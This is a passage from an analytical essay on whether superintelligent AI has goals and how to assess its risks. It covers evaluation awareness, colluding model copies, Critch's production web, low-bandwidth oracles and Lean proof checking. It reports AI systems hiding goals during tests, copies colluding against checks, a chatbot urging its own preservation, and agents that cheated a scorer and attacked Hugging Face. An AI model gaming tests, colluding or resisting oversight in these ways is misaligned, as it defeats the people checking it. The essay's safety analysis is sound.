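A system may also recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported a rise in this "evaluation awareness". Testers can count only the cases in which a model gives some sign of having noticed. A system is especially likely to recognise the alloy experiment as a test, because the question comes with a story about shutting the system down.

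Recognising a test is harmless in a system without goals, because it has no reason to answer differently. It matters only if the system has a goal that it could protect by behaving well until the test is over, like the inner optimisers discussed earlier. A clean result is therefore most trustworthy for systems without goals, which least needed testing. A bad result is informative in either case. LawZero's proposed search for dangerous Predictors has the same asymmetry, since finding one would be more informative than finding none.

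Looking inside the network might avoid some of these problems. MacDermott and colleagues think that if researchers could work out the algorithm a network has learned, they might be able to infer which outcomes it steers towards, including ones nobody had thought to measure, and the answer might also hold in unfamiliar situations. They hope to apply their score to a network's internal states. But in 2024 they said this kind of research was still in its infancy and tests of behaviour were more practical for the time being.

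Even a complete reading of the weights might not settle whether a system has goals. Grace's household robot would keep a house tidy by reflex, without storing the goal of a tidy house. An inspector who found no stored goal would be right, but would still have to work out what its reflexes would do in a house the robot has never seen.

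## Whether there is a single system to ask about

Anyone looking for goals in a system first has to decide where the system begins and ends. In the earlier example, a thermostat failed a test for goals by itself but passed when tested together with its designers. A superintelligence could pose the same problem, since it might consist of millions of copies of one program or thousands of different programs that share the work.

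Having goals and being an individual are separate properties, and all four combinations of having or lacking them are possible. An individual here means one bounded and lasting thing to which people can ascribe beliefs, goals or acts.

| | One individual | Many separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| Has goals | A planner, such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser | A company that keeps seeking profit while its staff and owners change |
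| Has no goals | An oracle that only reports probabilities | A market, whose prices result from millions of separate trades |

The rows describe the whole, not its members. Everyone who trades wheat has a goal, but the resulting price doesn't have to be one that anybody aimed for. The company is a borderline case, because the law treats it as one person that can sign contracts and pay fines.

Most arguments for safety so far concern an oracle or something like it. LawZero's theorem, for example, covers one Predictor, not several that interact. If superintelligence turns out to be more like a company or a market, those arguments cover only its parts.

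### Drexler's services

Drexler thinks a pool of AI systems would count as generally intelligent if together they could do theoretical physics and biomedical research, design spacecraft, and automate the development of new AI, even if no single system could do all of this. When someone needs a service that doesn't exist, a development service builds it. Development services can also build better development services, so the technology can keep improving without any program that rewrites itself. The pool can supply agents, but it doesn't need one at its centre.

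Safety researchers had often assumed that a collection of rational agents would amount to one large agent. Drexler calls the case for this "extraordinarily weak", partly because a group of rational members need not be rational as a whole. Suppose, for example, that three services vote on three plans. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each service's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle, so no utility function describes them. Drexler adds that a client can take a question to one service or to its competitor, which is impossible with a single agent.

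He thinks this arrangement is safer for several reasons. Developers can test each component separately and reuse the ones that work. They can also limit the information a component receives, so it can't pass on information it never had. They can monitor which services a system calls. If a system that organises food production calls a service for making neurotoxins, for example, that should trigger a warning. They can also use some services to propose plans and others to check those plans for flaws.

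The last measure helps less if the checkers tend to make the same mistakes. If each of three checkers misses 10% of dangerous plans, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one plan in 1,000. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, all three will miss about one in 20. Drexler relies on diversity among the systems, which is harder to get if every service runs on the same few language models.

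Drexler also expected optimisation to make components narrower. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, and he thought an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle. This expectation now looks wrong, since a leading language model can translate, write code and plan a journey. In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter published online by Antikythera, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas suggests that even narrow training can produce general ability. He thinks a powerful enough handwriting recogniser, trained on enough handwritten treatises, could hold a philosophical conversation. If he is right, a system given a bounded task may still have general abilities.

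The services could also form an agent when someone connects them. Suppose a supermarket chain links five. One forecasts demand, one proposes prices, one predicts the profit from each proposal, one posts the most profitable prices, and one compares the takings with the forecast. Each finishes its task in a second and remembers nothing. If a competitor opens next door, the takings fall and the system tries new prices until profits recover. If price cuts started to drive customers away, the predictions would change and prices would rise. The system therefore steers towards profit and would act differently if its actions had different effects, though none of the five services does this alone.

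Drexler accepts that people can build complex agents out of services, and that "there is no bright line between agents and non-agents". He worries that agent-like behaviour might emerge unintentionally, and thinks systems that people deliberately build to make money without limit would be particularly hard to deal with. His argument shows that superhuman ability doesn't require a central agent, but not that a pool of services would never develop one. The supermarket's owner can at least read the goal in the step that ranks prices. A goal that emerged from interactions among many companies' services might not be written down anywhere.

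### What counts as the system in a language model

Drexler's model assumes that people can tell one component from another, which is difficult with language models. Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) takes its title from Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens that share one root system. By some estimates the grove is the largest organism on Earth, though each tree seems to be an individual because someone can fell it and leave the rest standing. People could reasonably disagree about whether a tree grown from a cutting in another valley was part of Pando.

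"The AI" is at least as ambiguous. It could mean a single conversation, which has its own history and ends when the user leaves, or the weights, which millions of conversations share. It could mean a family of models that keeps its name and manner through many updates, or a large group of models that behave alike because developers trained them in similar ways. It could also mean the character a model plays. The same weights can support a polite assistant and a sneaky one, and Kulveit thinks developers could probably recreate a character quite faithfully by training different weights on enough examples. A commenter on the essay adds programs that pass work between several models, where the models leave notes for one another.

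Whether "the AI" has goals depends on which of these the term refers to. A character can have goals that the weights don't, like the swindler in the earlier discussion of text predictors. So someone who says a model has no goals might be wrong about a character in the conversation, even if they are right about the weights.

The distinction also affects how people could stop it. Closing the window ends the conversation, and retraining the weights changes every later conversation. But deleting the weights might not remove the character if somebody had saved enough of its text to train another model. Kulveit illustrates this with a story he had ChatGPT write, in which a chatbot tries to persuade a user to preserve it in this way.

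Kulveit thinks human ideas of individuality mislead researchers in two opposite ways. Researchers may expect a model to be too stable, and so read too much into what it does in one artificial dilemma. Or they may overlook cooperation between systems that look separate. To illustrate this, he suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard because the same brain controls both hands. Similarly, if developers set two copies of a model to check each other, the copies could cooperate instead.

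Kulveit also argues that copies could coordinate without exchanging messages. A copy can predict how systems like itself will act, take this as evidence about what it will do itself, and act accordingly. This argument comes from decision theory rather than experiments, though he guesses that researchers could already demonstrate some abilities of this kind. Such coordination is less of a worry with an honest predictor, which has no goals for its copies to pursue together. But the copies would still share blind spots, so having them check one another would add little protection.

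### Patterns that outlast their participants

Some patterns of behaviour don't depend on any particular participant. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch calls such a process "robust" because it continues after a disturbance, and "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't matter who does which part.

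Critch's main example is the "production web". Companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they no longer need human workers or customers. Their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch tells several versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and banks either lose their role or automate themselves. Every version ends the same way because competition keeps pushing companies to automate.

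Removing participants might not help much, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose automated companies start with 1% of output and grow by 20% a year, while all the others grow by 5%. The automated companies overtake the others after about 34 years. If a government shut down half of the automated companies' production along the way, it would delay this by only about five years. If it instead held their growth to 10% a year from the start, they would take about 99 years to overtake the others. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, similarly says that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, regulation or unions, can explain the outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

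Critics ask why a company would destroy what its own shareholders need if its software served them faithfully. A company may do so because it causes only a small part of the total damage. Suppose 1,000 companies can each gain £10 million from a practice that does £50 million of damage, spread evenly over the owners of all 1,000. Each company's owners gain £10 million and lose only £50,000 from their own company's decision. But if every company does it, each group of owners gains £10 million and loses £50 million. Faithful software could therefore still lead to a result that all the owners regret. However, they would have a strong reason to agree on a law against the practice, and honest AI advisers could help them see that early. Extinction would require those efforts to fail as well.

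The production web resembles gradual disempowerment, but Critch focuses here on what people should try to change. He recommends both giving each agent strong preferences against harming people and reducing the competitive pressure. He doesn't call the process itself an agent, because he thinks this would cause more confusion than it's worth. That seems sensible, since competition can push an economy in one direction without having beliefs or plans. But it makes the market in the table less reassuring, because a market with no goals may still return to the same harmful course after people interfere with it.

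Agüera y Arcas draws the boundary much more widely. He thinks AI may be the next "major evolutionary transition", with people and machines as the parts. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry use the term for cases where things that used to reproduce independently combine into a larger whole that only reproduces as a unit. The parts specialise, and new ways of storing and passing on information develop. Complex cells and insect colonies arose in this way. Agüera y Arcas also counts cities and industry, because city dwellers have specialised so far that they couldn't survive alone.

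He therefore doesn't expect superintelligence to arrive as a separate thing. He says humanity is "already collectively superintelligent", although its members are only fairly clever. In one study he cites, most people couldn't draw a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain in the right places, even if they owned a bicycle. He considers a language model a compressed version of what people collectively know.

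The comparison is useful because it shows that great collective ability doesn't require a central mind. Humanity developed quantum mechanics and nuclear weapons without having one set of goals. But AI doesn't clearly fit the biologists' first criterion, since people can still reproduce without it and language models never lived independently. Being part of a larger whole also doesn't guarantee safety, because bodies routinely destroy their own cells. And if humanity already counts as a superintelligence, the word no longer refers only to the artificial systems whose risks people want to assess.

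### The attack on Hugging Face

The question of what counts as one system became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on six days of work that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The incident is good evidence of how hard it can be to say who or what acted. It is no evidence about systems without goals, because these agents had tasks, could act on other computers and worked for days towards their goals.

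According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board, at first to help one another cheat on a test of hacking ability. The attack grew out of this, and about 700 of the agents joined it. The agent that set up the board had decided that it couldn't solve its own task legitimately. It passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed a significant part of the research into cheating.

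Hundreds of other agents took part, although one could hold the second agent responsible as the organiser. The most common reason they gave was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, while some wanted the solution to their own task. Bengio argues that agents with overlapping goals have a reason to work together. On his account, many separate agents acted, each for its own ends.

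A single internal OpenAI model was behind most of the activity, so one could also say that the model acted. But the weights alone don't explain which agents took part, because another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and about 500 agents on the message board did not join the attack.

Some evidence supports treating the group as the unit. The agents wrote of a "collective" and recruited some members to end their own runs early so that the others could learn from the result. An agent aiming only to pass its own test would have had little reason to end its run early. The word "collective" is weaker evidence, because the models were trained on human writing, which often describes teams and sacrifices.

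Or perhaps no particular group mattered, and the tests would have led other agents to do much the same. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, well before this group formed. Researchers could check this by rerunning the test in isolation without the organiser. If another agent took over its role, the incident would look more like Critch's walk to the restaurant. If the cheating stopped, blaming the organiser would make sense.

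### When no single system did it

If a superintelligence is a pool of separate services, there may be no single system to question. Each service could answer truthfully about its own task while none had information about what the pool as a whole was doing. A supermarket's forecasting service, for example, could explain why it predicted lower bread sales, but not why the shop next door had closed. Testers would have to decide which companies' services belonged to the combined system, then study that system as a whole.

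Correcting the system would also be harder. Developers can retrain a single oracle that gives bad answers, but if they retrain one service in a large pool, other services may offset the change, or customers may switch to a competitor that hasn't made the same change. In the Hugging Face case, the agents belonged to one company, which could stop them, but no company has that power over a whole market.

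It can also be hard to tell which AI is responsible for a harm. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, starts from the question "Which AI Did It?" and points out that AI systems have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. Even today, what looks like one agent is often several instances of different models. Lawmakers dealt with a similar difficulty long ago by treating a company as a legal person. They could require every AI agent to have a registered owner who pays for any damage, so that victims would know whom to sue. But registration would help less if the harm came from interactions among thousands of agents, since each owner could show that its own agent had worked as intended.

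That defence could be true. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a collection of safe agents isn't necessarily safe. Even simple pricing programs with no goals can show this. Suppose one bookseller's program always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival's program always charges 30% more than the first. Either rule is harmless against a fixed price, but together they raise prices by about 29% every round, so a £20 book costs more than £3,000 after 20 rounds.

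In that example, each bookseller could prevent the problem with a price limit. Choosing a limit is harder when the harm is unfamiliar and no single organisation can see the whole system. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, therefore maps both the risks that arise when agents from different organisations interact and who can act on them.

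## What can be established without knowing any goals, and how to state the risk

Some limits on a superintelligence would hold whether it was one system or thousands, and whether or not it had goals. For example, it couldn't send a signal faster than light or recover a number that nobody had recorded. These limits rule out some dangers and cap how severe others could be, but they don't show that it would be safe.

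### Limits of the world and of computation

If someone picks a four-digit code at random, writes it in a letter, and burns the letter, a superintelligence's first guess at the code has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, however much it can work out about the writer from other letters. Scientific questions can be like this too. If two theories make all the existing data equally likely, the data can't change the odds between them, however well a system reasons, and someone has to make a new observation to tell them apart. But nobody knows how much can be learned from the data that already exist. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from sequences and structures that biologists had been collecting for decades without being able to make such predictions themselves.

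Weather, by contrast, is hard to predict because small measurement errors grow. If an error doubles every two days, measuring ten times more precisely extends a useful forecast by less than a week. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow fastest, so each further improvement in precision adds less time. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at roughly two weeks, though they dispute the exact figure. In LawZero's example, the Predictor gave a 5% chance of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Years ahead, even a superintelligence could do little better than report how often it rains there at that time of year. People can therefore estimate its honest answer without knowing how it reasons.

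Genewein and colleagues list the weather, living organisms and economies among the systems that computers may be unable to simulate precisely enough. Experiments on these systems have to run in real time, so a superintelligence might have to wait ten years to learn what a drug does after ten years. This would slow some dangerous research as well as useful research, but it would give less protection against damage that doesn't require a precise forecast, such as burning down a forest.

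Physics also limits computation. The Landauer principle, one of the limits Genewein and colleagues list, sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At room temperature, one gigawatt is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures per second. At that rate, a machine that erased one bit per guess would need about 10⁴⁰ years to try every possible 256-bit encryption key, so no superintelligence will break good encryption that way. It might find a shortcut, though, and ruling that out would require a proof covering every possible algorithm.

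Computer scientists have few theorems of this kind and rely heavily on conjectures instead. One of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, failed in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions all at once. Each condition gives values for three variables and holds if at least one of them has the value given. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The hypothesis, from 1999, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows like 2^(*cn*) in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero.

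OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, were helping to organise an independent review of OpenAI's proof. A month later, Cook (2026) described a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as false and examines what becomes of the hundreds of results that assumed it. Anyone who had relied on those results to set limits on what a superintelligence could do would have had to find other grounds for those limits.

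The practical limit has hardly moved, however. Anthropic's algorithm takes time

2^*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

and the exponent falls behind *n* so slowly that the gain appears only for enormous problems. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* compares the proved running time with that of the best earlier method. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds, in a simplified model, that algorithms of this type gain nothing for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Brunner and colleagues add that a weaker conjecture remains plausible. It would still rule out an algorithm that takes time 2^√*n*, which for 10,000 variables would mean 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. And *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) names several network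 problems to which nobody is known to have extended the new algorithms.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove a limit that was previously only conjectured. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs in November that some algebraic expressions are easy to define but can't be calculated efficiently by arithmetic. If the proofs are right, this limit applies to every superintelligence. But it doesn't settle the more famous question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check can also be solved efficiently.

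Even a proven limit may apply only to the worst case. No procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will eventually stop, but people can still tell for many particular programs. A superintelligence could likewise solve most practical cases of a problem that is hard in general. Most of the powers that people worry about are well within the known limits. Genewein and colleagues conclude that these limits don't easily show whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

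### How much harm a few bits can do

People can also set a limit themselves by restricting what a system can output. Suppose it can give only one of *N* answers, and let *p*₁, …, *p*_*N* be the probabilities of some disaster after each answer. Even a system that knew all these probabilities and wanted the disaster could do no better than choose the answer with the largest. None of the probabilities is negative, so the largest can't exceed their sum:

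max *p*ᵢ ≤ *p*₁ + … + *p*_*N* = *N* × (average of the *p*ᵢ).

The average risk over all possible answers is the risk when the answer is drawn at random. A system limited to *b*-bit answers has 2^*b* possible answers, so it can raise the probability of any event to at most 2^*b* times what it would be with random answers.

The bound holds even if the system knows things that nobody else knows, because it holds separately in every possible state of the world, and therefore also on average. It also covers a conversation, even one in which people choose each question based on the previous answer. A sequence of *b* coin flips would reproduce the system's answers exactly with probability 1/2^*b*, so random answers would lead to the disaster at least 1/2^*b* times as often as the system's answers do.

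If random answers carry a one-in-a-million risk, a single yes-or-no answer can raise it to two in a million at most. Ten answers can raise it to at most about one in a thousand. Twenty answers could multiply the risk by up to 1,048,576, so the bound no longer rules anything out. A forecast in whole percentages has 101 possible values, so three forecasts have more than a million combinations. Developers also have to count everything else the system can vary. If it could choose among 1,024 distinguishable moments at which to answer, its timing alone would add ten bits, the equivalent of ten more yes-or-no answers.

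This is only an upper limit on the risk, since twenty answers about rainfall would probably do no harm. The bound is valuable because it assumes nothing about goals, honesty or intelligence. Its weakness is the comparison with random answers, which has to assume that people take those answers seriously. The bound therefore helps only where nearly all the possible answers are harmless. Suppose operators ask whether a new microbe is safe to release, and will follow the answer. A coin flip would release it half of the time. If the microbe is deadly, the risk with random answers is already 50%, and a limit of one bit offers no protection. The earlier bank example has the same problem, because 71 of the 101 possible percentages would start a run.

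Armstrong and O'Rourke used the same idea in their low-bandwidth oracle. Their worst-case assumption is an arbitrarily intelligent system that wants to escape and has at least one output that would free it. The developers restrict it to a list of permitted answers that excludes any that might lead to escape. For general questions, they could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. If the list contains no dangerous answer, the oracle can't escape by answering once, whatever its goals. The factor of 2^*b* is useful when the developers aren't sure the list is safe.

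Answers that are safe separately can be dangerous together. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, developers trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. The oracles could collude, each giving a half that is harmless by itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can check and score the first half before they run the second oracle. They would also reward an oracle only for its next answer, so that it has no reason to plan across a series of answers. A predictor without goals wouldn't collude, but people who limit the bits don't have to assume that it has no goals.

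Limiting the system to short answers also makes it less useful, because the inequality applies to good events as much as to bad ones. One yes-or-no answer can at most double the chance that research leads to a cure. A short answer helps most when people have already narrowed the options, as when doctors must choose between two treatments. It helps very little when people want the system to come up with something they haven't considered, such as a new treatment, which is the main reason to build a superintelligence.

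### Outputs that people can check

A long answer can be safe to trust if people can check it without trusting its source. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. In the programming language Lean, an author writes each step of a proof in a form that a computer can check against fixed rules. A dishonest author gains nothing by lying, because the computer rejects false steps.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows how much this matters. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. Within a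 day it withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. It withdrew the three because a sign error in one had invalidated a construction that the other two used.

Mathematicians still have to check the manuscripts without a Lean version by reading them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal check. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones. The model's mistakes took time to find, even though none of this suggests that it meant to mislead anybody.

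The length of a Lean proof hardly affects how much work people must do to check it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of code. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) recounts that a day later two organisations that maintain Lean and its library said they had "full confidence" in the proof. Nobody had read all the code by then. The computer had checked the steps, so people mainly had to check that the statement it proved was the Riemann hypothesis.

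That last task is easy to neglect. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, doesn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) adds that Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution. Similarly, the Lean version of OpenAI's 3-SAT result confirms a slightly weaker bound than the paper claims. The checking program might also have a flaw. A system trained to produce proofs that pass could stumble on it, much as the agents discussed earlier found ways to trick their graders. It therefore helps to use several independently written checkers, such as the three that Anthropic's proof about algebraic expressions passed.

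Developers could combine a formal check with a narrow channel by showing people only the checker's verdict on a proof. A proof of 17 million lines could hide many bits of information, but the verdict conveys only one bit. Mathematicians would be unhappy with this, because they want to know why a theorem is true, but it would suit someone who only needs to know that a piece of software meets its specification.

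Most plans have no comparable check. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) gives a purely mathematical example. In 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a short round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the map could confirm its length, 855,597 units. Proving that no shorter route existed took another 14 months and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. A few months in, the researchers could already say that a better route would save at most 69 units. The article recommends that AI systems report such margins along with their plans.

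Outside mathematics, we often have no basis for calculating a margin. A proof that the carbon-absorbing microbe in the earlier example will stop spreading in 2060 would have to start from a description of the microbe, the oceans and everything that lives in them. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the description, but not that the description is accurate.

Forecasts are no easier to check. People can learn little from one outcome about whether a probability was right, and after a disaster that ended civilisation they could observe no more outcomes. For rare disasters, they would need an impossible number of outcomes. By the earlier calculation for test questions, ruling out a one-in-a-million risk with 95% confidence would take about three million cases in which nothing went wrong.

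Checking that an answer is correct also doesn't show that it is harmless. A fast method of breaking encryption could come with a flawless proof. After the Riemann announcement, Yudkowsky argued in a comment quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". That includes breaking into computers as well as proving theorems, because an attacker can easily see whether a break-in worked. AI may therefore become superhuman soonest at tasks with clear tests, including some of the most dangerous ones, while its advice on politics or ecology remains harder to improve and to check.

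### What an aimless system does by default

Limits and checks leave many questions open, and people tend to answer them with assumptions. Some assume that a system that wants nothing will leave the world roughly as it was, because a disaster takes sustained effort and nothing would supply it. Others assume that a very powerful source of outputs will disturb the world whether or not anyone aims it, because human life depends on many conditions staying within narrow ranges.

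Bengio and colleagues rely on a version of the more hopeful assumption. Their safety theorem covers only harms that would not happen by chance and that require many coordinated errors. That limit is reasonable for a theorem about hidden goals, since a hidden goal would produce coordinated errors. But the theorem does not cover a disaster that requires only one wrong answer.

A greenhouse with 20 dials, each of which suits the plants over a tenth of its range, illustrates the pessimistic assumption. Setting all the dials at random would produce a livable greenhouse once in 10²⁰ attempts, on average. But starting from good settings and moving each dial very slightly would almost never kill a plant. Both assumptions are right about the greenhouse, but for changes of different sizes. Which one applies to the system depends on how large a change its outputs make, and whether many small changes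 add up.

Suppose a system gives a million answers, and each pushes some quantity, such as the level of public debt, one unit up or down. If the pushes are independent and equally likely to go either way, the net change will typically be about 1,000 units. If they average 0.01 units upwards, the bias adds about 10,000. A slight shared bias can therefore have a larger effect than all the random errors together. This can happen without the system having a goal, as long as its mistakes are similar and the public consults it constantly. People might notice the debt rising and correct for it, but they would be slower to notice a change in something that nobody measures.

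Neither assumption is a good default for every use. A system that estimates rainfall for farmers makes small changes that the world can easily absorb, and it would be odd to demand proof that it won't end civilisation. But a system that designs organisms for release makes changes that can multiply by themselves. Its lack of a motive is then little reassurance, and the designers should have to show that the organisms are safe.

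### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Specialists in natural disasters usually divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a flood, the hazard is the rising river, the exposure is the number of houses on the flood plain, and the vulnerability is how badly water damages them. The same division works for a system without goals. The hazard is an output that would do harm if somebody acted on it, the exposure is the number of decisions that depend on the system, and the vulnerability is the chance that a bad output gets past people's checks and causes harm.

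Suppose officials take 10,000 important decisions a year on a system's advice. One answer in 100,000 is disastrously wrong, and the officials miss 5% of such errors. The expected number of disasters is

10,000 × (1/100,000) × 0.05 = 0.005 a year,

or one in 200 years. Now suppose the developers make the system ten times more accurate. The officials come to trust it, use it for a million decisions a year, and miss half of its errors. The expected number becomes

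1,000,000 × (1/1,000,000) × 0.5 = 0.5 a year,

or one every two years. The better system causes a hundred times as many disasters, and nothing about its goals has changed.

The multiplication assumes that errors are equally likely whether or not anyone will catch them. That is plausible for a system without goals. But a system with a bad goal could save its harmful answers for when nobody was looking, and an attacker would look for such moments too. People then couldn't use the average rate at which officials catch errors to estimate the risk. So even when the absence of goals doesn't lower the risk, it lets people learn more about the risk from ordinary experience.

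### Which thresholds presuppose goals

Regulators and companies have mostly set their thresholds by the hazard, particularly by what a model can do. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess four large-scale risks. Three are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A question-answering system without goals could pose any of these. The fourth is loss of control, which the Code links to power-seeking, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Companies set their own risk tiers, which they must define by a model's capabilities and may also define by its propensities, meaning what it tends to do.

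The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level for biology if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known threat, which requires only good answers. One way to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks was to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal. This requires an agent, but the user supplies the goal. OpenAI also listed areas for further research, including models that deliberately do badly in tests or undermine their safeguards. These behaviours presuppose that the model has goals, and OpenAI set no thresholds for them.

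Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy combined the two approaches in its 2025 versions. One threshold was the ability to help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, and another was the ability to do the work of a junior researcher at the company. Whether a model reached either threshold depended only on its capabilities. But if a model reached the research threshold, Anthropic also had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that models pursue misaligned goals. That threshold could still be applied to a system like LawZero's Predictor, but the required explanation would depend on the disputed tests for goals.

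Capability thresholds work quite well for a superintelligence that has no goals, because developers can apply them without having to identify any. They work less well for harms that come from reliance. A forecasting system could start bank runs without crossing a weapons threshold, and a model's test scores don't measure how often ministers overrule it. Someone would have to measure exposure and vulnerability separately, after deployment, and a developer may not have the information to do that.

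### The routes to harm

The different routes to harm need different conditions and leave different evidence.

| Route to harm | What it requires | What people could observe beforehand | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal forms inside the network | Training that favours such a goal or produces it by accident | Answers that change with their consequences for the system; cheating in tests | Whether a clean test means no goal or a hidden one |
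| Owners turn the system into an agent | A program that picks actions by their predicted results | The program's code; how much human review firms drop | What a plan for a harmless-looking goal would involve |
| Users carry out a ruinous plan in good faith | An ambitious request and a flaw that nobody notices | The plan itself; small trials of it | Dangers unlike anything in the data |
| A forecast makes itself come true | Readers who react to it | Reactions to earlier forecasts | Reactions in a crisis without precedent |
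| An attacker uses honest answers | Access, intent and materials | How much the system helps novices and experts; suspicious orders | Whether a cheap recipe for mass destruction exists |
| Institutions stop needing people | AI that replaces most workers | The share of taxes that comes from wages; how often officials overrule the system | When the change becomes irreversible |
| Many services interact badly | Connected systems that nobody oversees as a whole | Small incidents; simulations | How the whole behaves outside the conditions tried |
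| Something nobody has thought of | Unknown | Possibly near misses | Even the kind of harm |

Only the route in the top row requires a goal that nobody chose. LawZero's safety theorem addresses that route, and the others would remain even if it succeeded completely. The evidence is also better for some routes than for others. Economists can track the share of taxes that comes from wages each year, whereas a test for hidden goals may be least reliable when the goal is most dangerous. The bottom row is mainly a reason to introduce powerful systems slowly enough to stop when something unexpected happens, and it can't guide any more specific precaution.

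### Why one overall probability would mislead

The risks from these routes are hard to combine into a single chance of disaster, partly because the routes overlap. If three routes each have a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 10% if they always occur together, 27% if they're independent, and 30% if no two can occur together. Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. The outcomes also range from a failed bank to human extinction, so anyone giving a single figure would have to specify which outcomes count as a disaster.

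An average can also hide how far apart the estimates behind it are. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the two starting assumptions. She puts the risk at 0.2% if aimless outputs leave the world roughly as it was and at 60% if they disturb a fragile world, so her overall figure is about 30%. Good evidence about which assumption holds would move that figure towards 0.2% or 60%. A government that saw only the 30% wouldn't learn that the most useful thing it could fund is research on which assumption holds for its intended use.

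The figure also depends on how people choose to use the system. The same Predictor could give ten yes-or-no answers a year to a panel of chemists, or advise every bank and ministry in the world. A probability that averages over these uses is partly a forecast of what governments will permit, so governments can't use it to decide which uses to permit.

A treasury that has to divide money between pandemics and AI can use a separate estimate for each route to harm, with its conditions stated, and combine them for the decision at hand. It does need numbers, because it must compare the risks somehow, and officials who refuse to name a number often end up acting as if it were zero. Carlsmith's estimate was useful partly because readers could see which systems it covered and argue with it. For a system that recommends drug doses in 500 hospitals, a developer might estimate that between one and ten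 serious errors a year will reach patients if a pharmacist checks every dose. The developer should add that this range doesn't cover mistakes that the pharmacists and the system have both learned from the same textbooks.
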